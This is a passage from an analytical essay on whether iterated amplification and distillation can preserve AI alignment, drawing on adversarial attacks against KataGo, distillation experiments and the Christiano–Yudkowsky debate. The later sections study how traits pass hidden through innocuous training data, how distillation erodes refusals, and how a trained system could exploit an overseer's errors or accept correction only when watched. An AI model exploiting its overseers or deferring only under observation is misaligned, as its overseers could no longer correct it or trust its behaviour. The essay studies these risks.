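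DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, aims directly for an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. It approximated one even though Stratego's game tree is about 10^175 times larger than Go's. Tseng and colleagues call DeepNash and PSRO promising but tested neither in Go.

They also suggest letting the program keep learning while adversaries train against it. All the adversaries described here could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as they needed, and a changing victim would be harder to study. A participant in the forum thread made a simpler proposal, to train KataGo partly on a board whose opposite edges connect. Ring-like shapes are more common on such a board, but skills learned there might not transfer to the ordinary one.

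The newest KataGo network in these attacks dates from May 2024. That month, the KataGo project began releasing stronger networks with a larger design. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these because they would have had to change their own software substantially. It is therefore still unknown whether KataGo's networks from 2025 and 2026 could withstand a newly trained adversary.

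## Tests of amplify-and-distill outside board games

KataGo misjudges some positions badly, but the rules of Go eventually determine who won. Christiano designed IDA for tasks where no such rules determine the outcome, and where the slow process may be a person working with assistants or a model that reasons at length in words. Researchers who work on these tasks usually call the system being copied the teacher and the copy the student. A student may lose a desirable property of its teacher, inherit an unwanted one, or develop an error the teacher doesn't have.

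### Learning without an answer key

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, ran the loop on five small computing problems. They could calculate the correct answers, but did not use them to train the amplified model. The problems were:

- applying a permutation, a rule that rearranges 64 items, up to 63 times and finding where one item ends up
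- working out the value of a variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to one another
- adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern
- finding the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links
- finding the label of the tree that contains a given point

The permutation problem shows how the system breaks up a question. Let σᵏ(x) be the position of item x after k applications. The rules are

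σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find σ¹³(x), the system first queries the model in training for σ⁶(x). If the answer is y, it queries the model for σ⁶(y), then looks up σ of that result. The model answers both queries directly, without breaking them up further, and only the lookup is certain to be correct.

Training runs four processes in parallel:

1. H breaks a question into subquestions, the model X answers them, and H combines the answers. H would be a person in the full proposal, but here it is a hand-written program.
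2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate H's decisions.
3. H′ and X answer many more questions together.
4. X learns to give these joint answers directly.

X begins by answering at random, so at first it can learn only what H can work out without help, such as two or three applications of the permutation. Once X has learned those, H can use X to work out four to seven applications, then eight to fifteen, and so on.

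For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model on correct answers, using supervised learning. Amplification solved all five problems with at most a modest slowdown, although each question took about twice as much computation. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, depending on the problem.

X was always less accurate than the amplified system it copied, and its errors carried over to harder questions, which need several correct answers at once. Suppose copying adds errors to 0.1% of answers at each level, and every question above the first level depends on two answers from the level below. The error rates at the first five levels would then be about 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.7%, 1.5% and 3.1%. The actual losses in accuracy were small enough for X to learn to answer the hardest questions.

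The choice of training questions helped. Christiano and colleagues made sure that every subquestion also had a reasonable chance of appearing as a training question, so H rarely had to ask X something it had not been trained on. Self-play in Go does not ensure such coverage, as KataGo's mistakes about rings showed. For realistic tasks, the designers would have to construct a suitable set of questions.

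Christiano and colleagues supplied the method of breaking up questions, so their experiments give no evidence about whether people can do this for real problems. They also didn't test whether distillation is safe. They measured only whether answers to randomly generated test problems were correct, and did not search for inputs that would make X fail. X learns from finished question-and-answer pairs, so it may reach its answers by a method quite unlike H's.

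### Tree search over text

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A search could treat each token as a move, but a single token rarely affects the result much, so systems usually search over longer steps. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^1,200 possible steps of 256 tokens, compared with at most 362 possible moves per turn in Go. The search can try only a few of these steps, so it relies on the model to propose good ones.

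*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an attempt by the Chinese company DeepSeek to apply AlphaZero's method while developing its reasoning model R1. The developers prompted a model to mark the steps of its reasoning, ran MCTS over those steps guided by a trained value model, and used the resulting answers to train both the policy and the value model. They then repeated the process. To keep the search manageable, they limited how far it could extend each node of the tree, but this could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a value model that could guide each step accurately and keep improving.

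Search helped when DeepSeek paired it with an already trained value model, but the team could not make repeated rounds of search and training work well at scale. The main difficulty was therefore producing better answers to copy, rather than copying them. DeepSeek notes that its failure does not rule out the approach.

Checking the intermediate steps can make search more useful. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used MCTS to produce training data for small language models that solve maths problems. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), each step combines an explanation with Python code, which the system runs to check the step. After four rounds of training that began with 747,000 problems, the system, using a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 90.0% on the MATH benchmark and 53.3% on AIME, an American high-school competition. The system also searched when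 answering, so these scores don't show how much the policy had learned from search.

*DeepSearch* (2025) uses MCTS during reinforcement learning and divides each solution into at most about 64 steps of 256 tokens. It found that longer steps made the search less likely to discover a correct solution. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) says that mathematics suits these methods because its problems have clear solutions that a program can verify. A verified answer serves the same purpose as the result of a finished game in AlphaZero.

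More recent work applies the loop to written explanations. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), a model first trains on 15,000 positions explained by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In each later round, a search improves the model's explanations and the next version trains on them. The developers use Stockfish as an outside check, discarding an improved explanation if its line of play departs from the original with a move that Stockfish rates as worse. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also builds on expert iteration, but stores the search results in an executable form before expressing them in language.

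### Copying long reasoning

DeepSeek also trained smaller models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. These students still write out their reasoning, so the experiment tests whether a small model can learn to reason like a large one, not whether it can skip the reasoning. The table gives scores on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. For the students, the last column gives the score for the most common of 64 answers to each problem.

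| Model | Single answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 86.7% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 80.0% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 52.7% |

Majority voting, a simple form of amplification, raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score above R1's single-answer score. The student could therefore solve most of the problems, but not reliably on one attempt.

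Maths skills carried over better than science or programming skills. The smallest student scored 83.9% on a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without long reasoning. But it scored only 33.8% on graduate-level science questions and 16.9% on programming problems, where GPT-4o scored 49.9% and 32.9%. One possible reason is that a small model can store less factual knowledge, and worked solutions cannot fully make up for this.

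DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning without distillation. It scored 47.0% on AIME with single answers, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. In this case, copying a strong teacher worked better than learning from rewards.

*Learning through Internalization* (2026) studies a closer equivalent of AlphaZero's policy network, a model that learns to do without the slow process. A transformer first learns to write intermediate steps before its answer. Training then gradually removes these steps, so the network has to do them internally. The more steps it internalised, the less accurate it became on inputs generated by a different random process from the one used in training.

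The student therefore lost part of a desired ability. Li and colleagues' Gomoku programs had a similar limitation, since they learned defences mainly for familiar shapes. In earlier studies that *Learning through Internalization* cites, the method succeeded on several tasks, but on harder reasoning problems the internalised reasoning sometimes overfitted to particular patterns.

### Teacher hacking

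A student can get worse at a task as it learns to copy its teacher more closely, because the teacher makes mistakes. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, designed an experiment to detect this. They used a language model with 3 billion parameters as an oracle, treating its outputs as correct by definition. In the main experiment, they trained a teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million on 25,000 of the oracle's summaries. The student then learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities in 50 passes over a fixed set of 200,000 prompts and responses.

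Teacher hacking occurs when the student keeps moving closer to the teacher but further from the oracle. An invented example with two possible outputs shows how this can happen. The oracle gives the first output a probability of 0.7 and the teacher gives it 0.5. The student starts at 0.9 and moves towards the teacher:

| Student's probability | KL divergence from teacher | KL divergence from oracle |
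|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 0.154 |
| 0.7 | 0.087 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.082 |

At 0.7 the student matches the oracle exactly. Further training makes it copy the teacher's error, although its training loss continues to fall.

The experiment showed the same pattern. The student's distance from the teacher kept falling on prompts it had not trained on, which rules out ordinary overfitting. Its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. The effect was small, with the plotted distances from the oracle differing by only about 5%.

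Teacher hacking worsened when Tiapkin and colleagues used fewer distinct prompts but the same number of responses. It weakened when the teacher generated two or three responses to each prompt. It did not appear in the first one to three passes over the data, or when the teacher or student generated new responses throughout training. It most likely occurred because the student learned errors from its teacher, but the distances do not identify which outputs got worse.

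In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher supplies a probability for each possible next token. Training on the student's own text can create a new error. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports students that fell into loops, in one case repeating "I hope it is correct" 149 times. After enough repetitions, the teacher also assigns a high probability to another repetition. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63.

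The student can therefore reduce its loss without reasoning any better. DAgger's bound assumes that the expert can recover from the student's errors, but here the teacher's predictions train the student to continue them.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait from training data that appears to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and largely repeat the design:

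1. Researchers instruct a teacher to love a particular animal, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They remove every response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction.
4. They ask this student for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently in models with public parameters. Nief and colleagues trained one such model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 responses per trait. With Qwen's default system prompt, an instruction placed before each conversation, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, but it was 12.9% when they tested the same student with an empty system prompt.

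In another version, they used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT during both training and testing, and the share reached 97.9%. The trait depended heavily on context, so a test in the wrong context could miss it altogether.

The effect also depended on how Nief and colleagues trained the student. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small added matrix. The rank of this matrix limits how complex the change can be. Transfer was usually strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters, so they concluded that LoRA causes the effect.

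Later experiments contradict that conclusion, at least for small models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model even when they trained all of its parameters.

Cloud and colleagues had explained the effect by the teacher's and student's shared starting parameters. The reasoning is short if the changes are small. Suppose the student has parameters θ and the teacher has θ + Δ. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, the outputs differ by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The step's overlap with Δ is

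Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Whatever text the student trains on, the step therefore never points away from the teacher's overall change. That change includes whatever made the teacher love cats, although the argument doesn't show how much of this particular trait the student acquires.

The argument does not cover models with different starting parameters, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between such models. Tang and colleagues found some, but it was usually much weaker. They trained students on numbers from a biased teacher and compared them with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal was stronger than every control's, and the median increase in probability among those students only.

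| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, another model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a different form of transfer in which a shared starting point gave no advantage in any of eight comparisons. It attributes this to separately trained models learning to represent tokens in similar ways. A developer who chooses a student from another model family therefore can't assume that it won't pick up the teacher's traits. A loop that keeps training a single network, as AlphaZero does, meets the conditions under which Tang and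 colleagues found the strongest transfer.

The hidden signal can be fairly simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with numbers drawn independently at random, with the same frequencies. In Pythia, these random lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer for the traits they tested, compared with only 5–36% in OLMo. The lists don't mention any animal, so a filter for suspicious words would remove nothing.

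Students can also pick up unintended preferences by learning from the teacher's probabilities. In a further experiment, Pythia students generated ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for its ten most likely tokens at each point. Removing 43 tokens for animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer of a preference for bears but did not eliminate it. AlphaZero's visit shares are similarly detailed targets, so they can also carry unintended preferences.

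A student may also acquire a trait different from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that students often became more likely to name colours related to the teacher's favourite, so testing for that favourite alone could miss the change. Most of these experiments used harmless preferences, and they don't show how easily more complex behaviour, such as deception, would transfer.

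### Safety after distillation

Safety tests usually measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, including requests worded to get around its safeguards. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that distilling reasoning ability into models systematically weakened their safety, both when they answered quickly and when they reasoned first.

Distillation can make a student model less safe even when the training data is harmless. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) used ordinary instruction-following data, and some students became almost three times as vulnerable as before. For one student, based on Google's Gemma model, the rate of complying with harmful requests on the SORRY-Bench test rose by 35.32 percentage points. Training without the usual chat format reduced the loss of safety in ordinary chat tests but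 didn't fully prevent it.

These students lost safe behaviour they already had, which could happen even with a safe teacher. If the training data contains no harmful requests, the student sees no examples of the teacher refusing them, while training changes the parameters that produced the student's own refusals. The training loss does not measure this damage, just as it does not measure errors on Go positions that never occur in self-play.

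Adding harmful requests to the data does not always help. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tried to make students safer by training them on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to attempts to bypass its safeguards in several languages, but the students became less safe. The attempts succeeded against o1-mini itself in 3.1% of cases.

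The students may have copied and amplified the teacher's few failures. Alternatively, training on examples close to the line between acceptable and harmful may have damaged their existing safeguards. The paper proposes both explanations but does not test them separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The choice of teacher matters too. In deliberative alignment, a model learns to reason about safety before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained students on the reasoning of several teachers and found that larger or more capable teachers did not always produce safer students. A poor match could also make the student much less useful, as when a 14-billion-parameter student lost 48–57% of its utility after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

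The same experiments found safer answers among the responses the students could generate, even when a single response was unsafe. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used a similar ability to restore safety without an outside teacher. They steered a reasoning model towards refusing harmful requests, filtered its responses with a separate safety model, and trained the original model on those that passed. This resembles one round of amplification and distillation, because steering and filtering produce safer responses than the model normally gives.

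Lee and colleagues report that their method substantially improved safety while reasoning remained competitive. They warn that learning from an outside teacher can also restore safety but may weaken reasoning. Their method still relies on an outside judge, the filter that selects which responses the student learns from. If the filter misclassifies a harmful response as safe, the student trains on it.

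## From game-playing systems to aligned distillation: the argument premise by premise

The case for IDA resembles a proof by induction. Suppose people trust a model A. If amplification preserves A's aims, they can also trust a person working with many copies of A. If distillation copies that combined system closely enough, they can trust the next model, and the same reasoning covers every later round. Neither step is exact in practice, so the argument also needs premises about errors. In full, it assumes that:

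1. Amplification makes a system more capable without changing what it tries to do.
2. Distillation copies the amplified system closely enough to keep its abilities and its aims.
3. Errors do not build up over repeated rounds.
4. The failures that remain are rare enough, or harmless enough, for people to accept.

Go programs provide much more evidence about copying and errors than about aims. Their developers gave them a single aim, winning, which the rules define exactly.

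### Amplification and a system's aims

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano denied that tree search would preserve aims for a simple goal in the real world. When a commenter asked how anyone knew this, another commenter, Ofer, explained that MCTS maximises whatever goal its developers write down. If that goal differs from what people want, a strong enough search will exploit the difference. In Go, the written goal is the same as what people want, so searching harder can't reveal a gap. The success of search in Go is therefore no evidence that amplification preserves aims elsewhere.

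Christiano hoped instead that a policy already close to aligned might become both smarter and more aligned if it could "think longer". He thought designing such a method was tractable, and suggested building a candidate into AlphaGo Zero's architecture to get early feedback from experiments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged this hope in 2018. He argued that a system does not automatically share the aims of its parts. In the version of amplification that Christiano had described to him, many people each work for one day on a small piece of a problem, and nobody sees the whole. Yudkowsky compared them to good people who operate a computer by hand, one symbol at a time. They can't tell whether the program does harm, so their good intentions have no effect on it.

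He also gave an example from Go, in which a network's moves get somewhat better when it runs for more steps. A developer trains a second network to jump to the state that the original reaches after 100 steps, runs the original for another 200 steps from there, and trains again on the result. This loop resembles IDA, but nothing outside the network shows whether its moves are good. When running for longer stops helping, the loop stops improving too. Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo keeps getting better at winning because its search ultimately relies on an exact definition of winning, which this loop lacks.

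Christiano agreed that well-meaning people could jointly carry out a harmful optimisation. He argued that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, so developers can start with weak agents free of those pressures and combine the agents without adding any. He also accepted that amplification can't do better than a person with unlimited time to think, but he expected such a person to reach good enough answers.

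They still disagreed about whether people can divide difficult thinking into steps that are safe to combine, and Christiano wanted to settle this by experiment. Go programs can't provide the evidence, because the rules of Go already divide a search into moves and replies. The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues can't provide it either, because the researchers wrote the decomposition themselves.

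### Copying closely enough

Yudkowsky accepted that a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would have that person's aims and no hidden additions, but asked how quickly this assurance disappears as the copy gets worse. It might survive if the copy were the same person with slightly lower intelligence, but would not if the only test were whether human judges could tell the two apart, because the copy could then differ in any way the judges overlook.

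He also argued that exact copying takes more ability than good performance. It would be easier to build a program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, than one that imitates him so well that scholars could not tell their games apart.

Christiano hopes that imperfect copies will make many mistakes but never work towards a harmful goal, so that a less capable copy is still aligned. Game results give this some support, since a Hex network became about as strong as the search it copied without predicting the search's moves very accurately. But a harmful aim could affect a few decisions while barely changing a program's overall strength.

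In a later comment, Yudkowsky predicted that a network would mostly match its training target but make errors on scattered inputs that look ordinary, and that no realistic increase in computation would remove all of these errors. KataGo's errors about rings fit this prediction well. Christiano replied that he expects a lot of trial and error, which he finds acceptable if the work does not grow with the size of the AI project and people can do it while systems are still weak. He put the chance that alignment works like this at more than one third, and thought Yudkowsky would put the chance that it doesn't at more than 90%. KataGo's history supports Yudkowsky's view, because each repair held only until someone trained a new adversary, but this is evidence from only one program.

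Christiano had set out his own ideas for safer copying in February 2018, in a post on techniques for optimising worst-case performance. One technique is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model fail and then train it on them. New failures may become harder and harder to find. Suppose, as Christiano did, that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The thirtieth would then take about 34 years, and 1,000 times as much computation would uncover only about ten more. The model could still fail in the world in ways the developers never found.

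In KataGo's nine rounds of attack and defence, the computation needed for a new attack grew much more slowly than this. The ninth attack took less than twice the average. If the computation had doubled every round, the ninth would have taken about half the total. The slow growth is bad for the defender, since new attacks remained practical to find and there was no sign that KataGo was running out of weaknesses.

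Another technique is verification, which means proving that no input leads to unacceptable behaviour. This requires a precise description of what is acceptable. Christiano suggested using the slow overseer, or a trusted model of it, as that description, so that verification could turn a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one. In Go, the description would be the search. Verification can make a network only as reliable as the slow process it is checked against, so a network that provably matched KataGo's search would have avoided the premature pass but kept the error about rings.

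Christiano's remaining suggestion, transparency, is to examine how the model reaches its decisions. He argues that a dangerous failure requires the model to act intelligently towards a bad end, and that training can make a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. Researchers could therefore look for that part while the model handles ordinary inputs. Leela's forgotten puzzles show that a network can calculate the correct solution internally and still choose a different move. But the researchers already knew the solutions to those puzzles, and they would have no known answers to check against when looking for an unknown aim.

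### The price of a safe copying step

In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Ofer also objected that he expected safe distillation to produce systems too weak to compete. Even if these techniques make distillation safe, they restrict which models a developer can train and how, and a competitor without such restrictions could use the most capable training method available.

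Ofer imagined OpenAI building a generally capable AI as fast as possible on an annual budget of $10 million. The table gives Ofer's probabilities for how much longer an aligned version built with IDA would take.

| Time needed, relative to the fastest route | Probability of needing no more than this |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3% |
| 2 times | 5% |
| 5 times | 10% |
| 10 times | 30% |
| 100 times | 60% |

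These figures leave a 40% chance that the aligned version would take more than 100 times as long. They are guesses, and Ofer said no strong evidence pointed either way. They also assume a narrow form of IDA, in which distillation uses only supervised learning and whatever is needed to make it safe. Ofer still thought amplification might be the most promising approach to alignment, but expected it to need help from governments, such as limits on who can buy large amounts of computing power.

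Wei Dai, another commenter, had a similar expectation because a developer who optimises for efficiency alone will usually get more of it than one who also has to satisfy a safety constraint. Dai added that if a safe method makes little progress, it would be hard to tell whether safety and competitiveness conflict, the approach is poor, or the attempt was made too early.

The objection matters because Christiano set himself this standard. *Prize for probable problems* states his long-term goal of finding, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned counterpart that works nearly as well, and names AlphaZero-style learning as one of his targets. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he considered even a tenfold slowdown almost certainly fatal to a proposal. He was much more optimistic than Ofer about meeting the standard, and in 2017 had put the chance that his basic strategy could eventually train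 benign, state-of-the-art agents at perhaps as high as 50%.

In KataGo's nine rounds, the attacks took about a fifth as much computation as all of KataGo's training, and the program lost only a little strength. A developer could accept a safety measure with those drawbacks. But this one did not make the program safe against new attacks, so we still don't know how much computation a version that did would take, or how much strength the program would lose.

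### Errors over many rounds

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, questioned whether IDA could stay on course for as long as AlphaGo Zero does. Steiner argued that MCTS can look at future positions to judge how well it is doing, and that someone eventually wins the game, which keeps the policy grounded in reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable. He said this partly motivated the 2018 experiments, which tested whether a loop without access to correct answers would remain stable.

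Steiner later withdrew part of the argument, having misread Christiano's scheme as a search through the model's own predictions of a person. The scheme breaks tasks into parts, which made the analogy with Go "a lot tighter". Another commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that IDA also has some grounding, because someone has to answer the question at the bottom of every chain without help. Steiner accepted this for the training data but thought IDA still lacked a signal like the one in Go, where a simulated game produces a winner even if both sides play at random.

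Even game results are a limited signal, since KataGo's error about rings survived tens of millions of finished games. A result tests only the judgements that decided that game. In IDA, a person's judgement has to replace the game result, and people can also miss errors that the model's output doesn't reveal to them.

Alex Mennen (2018) argued in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that distillation in IDA need not preserve alignment perfectly, as long as it causes no alignment problem that the next amplification will fail to correct. Mennen reasoned from AlphaGo Zero, in which the search makes the program both more capable and better aimed at winning, and retraining the network loses a little of both. Since the program improves overall, the search must gain more than the retraining loses.

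A simple model makes this condition precise. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong after one round, d the share of new errors that each distillation adds, and r the number of errors in the next round that each existing error causes. Then

e(next) = r·e + d

If r is below 1, the error rate settles at d / (1 − r). If r is 1, it rises by d every round, and if r is above 1, it rises by more each round.

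In Leela's four-piece endgames, a 400-simulation search corrected all but 1.5% of the strong network's mistakes. With r at 0.015 and d at 0.1%, the error rate would settle at just over 0.1%. But r can vary greatly between kinds of error. KataGo lost nearly as many cyclic games with 4,096 visits as without search, so r is close to 1 for those errors. An average over all positions would hide this, because rings are so rare.

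IDA's supporters have proposed ways to keep r low. One is to put each question to several copies and take the majority answer. Suppose that every answer depends on two others, that three copies answer each question, and that a share s of all errors are common to all three copies. When errors are rare, r is then about 2s. If d is 0.1%, the error rate behaves as follows:

| Share of errors common to all copies | r | Error rate over many rounds |
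|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | Settles at about 0.125% |
| 50% | 1 | Rises by about 0.1 percentage points per round |
| 100% | 2 | Roughly doubles each round |

Voting therefore works only if most errors differ from copy to copy. Many errors do differ in DeepSeek's small distilled models, which is why majority voting raised their scores. But in KataGo's search, the same network makes every evaluation of a ring and is wrong in the same direction each time.

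The proposal for handling inputs that make every copy fail is to split complicated information into pieces so small that no copy ever sees a dangerous input. This assumes that simple inputs are safe and that the pieces still contain what matters. A ring of stones is a difficult case because every small section of it looks like an ordinary chain. To count its liberties correctly, the copies would need the kind of record that David Wu suspects KataGo's network lacks. A person designing the procedure might well think to include such a record, which is an advantage over relying on a network to discover it through training.

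### Rare failures and harmless failures

How many failures people can accept depends on how much harm each one can do. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes settings, where a system has to avoid its worst failures. By this definition, a Go program works in a low-stakes setting, but a system that can cause irreversible harm does not.

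Ordinary testing gives much weaker guarantees than high-stakes settings require. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one input in a million, testers need about 3 million random inputs without a failure, and the result applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that adding acceptable behaviour to the training objective gives a similarly weak guarantee.

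Ziegler and colleagues therefore tried adversarial training on a small task. A classifier had to filter out text in which someone gets injured, and people searched for examples it missed, using a tool built for the purpose. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by members of the team that attacked KataGo, attackers could still exploit the model after substantial adversarial training. Repairs to KataGo had a similar result, though the task was very different.

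Christiano would reply that he does not need to prevent most such failures. He calls a failure benign if the system performs poorly in an unfamiliar situation, even if an attacker benefits from it, and malign if the system stays competent but works towards an unintended goal. Benign failures can contribute to a catastrophe when the stakes are high, as human incompetence can, but they do not consistently favour the AI's goals over people's. He considers it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case.

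KataGo's failures are benign in this sense, which greatly weakens the inference from "attackers always find another way to beat KataGo" to "IDA cannot work". The argument depends on malign failures being preventable even where benign ones are not, and no experiment on Go programs has tested that.

Christiano notes that the distinction between the two can be unclear. If a system predicts what a person wants and then searches for the plan that best satisfies that prediction, a slight error in the prediction can lead a powerful search to find an effective plan for the wrong goal. An ordinary mistake in prediction then causes a malign failure. AlphaZero has the same structure, since its search optimises the predictions of a value network. Christiano hopes to avoid the problem by training systems to accept correction instead of acting on a fixed estimate of people's wishes, but he calls this hope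 highly speculative.

### Did KataGo fail in its aims or its competence?

A win rate doesn't show whether a program is trying to win and failing or trying to do something else. Mennen describes a Go program that tries to win but loses to moderately skilled players as aligned but not very capable, and one that skilfully steers games towards some other result as capable but misaligned. Combining a tree search with a value network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily could produce the misaligned kind.

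In a cyclic game, KataGo looks much more like the program that tries and fails. It predicts a win with great confidence, and its moves would often be reasonable if the ring were safe. Nothing suggests that it prefers positions with doomed rings, since an opponent needs more than 100 moves to produce one. On this reading, the attacks show that a strong program can lack a piece of knowledge, but they are little evidence on whether distillation can change a system's aims.

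Mennen also describes how the two cases can overlap. If AlphaGo Zero's value network overrates some bad positions, the search will look for ways to reach them, just as it would in the misaligned program. Mennen expected training to correct those values as it exposed bias in the program's predictions for later positions, but ordinary self-play did not correct them for rings.

This supports a broader reading of the attacks, in which any property that the training data do not test can fail in the same way, because the training loss does not distinguish outputs that reflect knowledge from outputs that reflect aims. In an example closer to aims, some distilled language models became more willing to comply with harmful requests after training on harmless data.

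The broader reading is right about the mechanism, but it does not show that aims are as fragile as knowledge of rings in Go. Positions with a large ring of stones in danger are rare, whereas a system's main aim influences nearly every decision and so gets far more training. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much this helps. Christiano thinks a willingness to accept correction may be fairly easy to learn and preserve. Yudkowsky thinks that deference conflicts with most ways of being highly capable, and that a network is therefore unlikely to learn it reliably from human-labelled examples.

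KataGo offers one way to look at their disagreement, because its training seems to have settled on a simple rule that gives the right answer in almost every position. The same tendency to learn simple rules would make alignment more robust if "accept correction" is the simplest rule that fits a model's training data, but would weaken it if a rule such as "accept correction when someone is checking" fits equally well and is easier to learn. We can't tell from board games which of these rules is simpler.

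### When the distilled model oversees another system

So far the distilled model has been the one that acts, but it could also judge another system's work, since a fast overseer can check many more outputs than a slow one. Its blind spots then become more dangerous. An acting model fails when it happens to receive a bad input or when someone attacks it, but the system an overseer judges may be rewarded during training for finding the overseer's errors.

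*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives this as a reason to assume the worst. If ten smart people look for hidden flaws in the plans of an unaligned AI, the AI will probably find a harmful plan whose flaw they miss. An invented example shows how quickly such a search pays off. Suppose an overseer gives its highest rating to one bad output in 100,000. A system that produces a single output will rarely benefit. If the system produces many and submits the one with the highest rating, the chance that at least one of these errors is among them is

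1 − 0.99999^N

where N is the number of outputs. This is 1% for 1,000 outputs, 63% for 100,000 and 99.995% for a million. The overseer's error rate is the same throughout, and only the effort spent looking for errors changes.

Even when nobody intends it as an attack, training a model on a fixed overseer's ratings also resembles the attack on KataGo, in which an adversary practised against a frozen copy of the program.

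*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares alignment methods in this respect. It calls the system that acts in the world the "main system" and any model that helps train or check it a "helper". The table gives the essay's subjective ratings of the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper.

| Method | Ability | Incentive | Risk of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
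| Reinforcement learning with a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, where AI helps people judge AI | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| IDA by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

IDA does fairly well because imitation learning does not reward a model for misleading its teacher. The model also has an incentive to avoid asking copies of itself questions that would make them fail, and it is well able to avoid them because it has detailed information about its own weaknesses. If one question in the tree does cause a failure, the bad answer can corrupt the answers that depend on it.

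The rating applies only to distillation by imitation. Christiano has said he prefers to train the new model to maximise the overseer's approval, which brings back the incentive to exploit errors. His main safeguard is that the overseer is an amplified system, with more computation than the model it trains and some access to that model's reasoning. More computation alone may not be enough, since KataGo lost most of its games to an adversary even when it searched thousands of times as much. But the adversary never had to explain its moves, so the attack did not test an overseer that can inspect the other system's reasoning.

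An overseer used only for a final check faces less pressure, because the system being checked can't improve by trial and error and may not know which tests to expect. Some pressure returns if developers use the results to decide which training runs to keep. The essay favours alignment methods that would still work with exploitable helpers, because its authors doubted that anyone would fix the helpers in time. In 2023 they put the chance of solving the problem before AI transforms society at 20%, and the chance that nobody ever solves it at 35%.

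### Where Go is the easier case, and where it is the harder one

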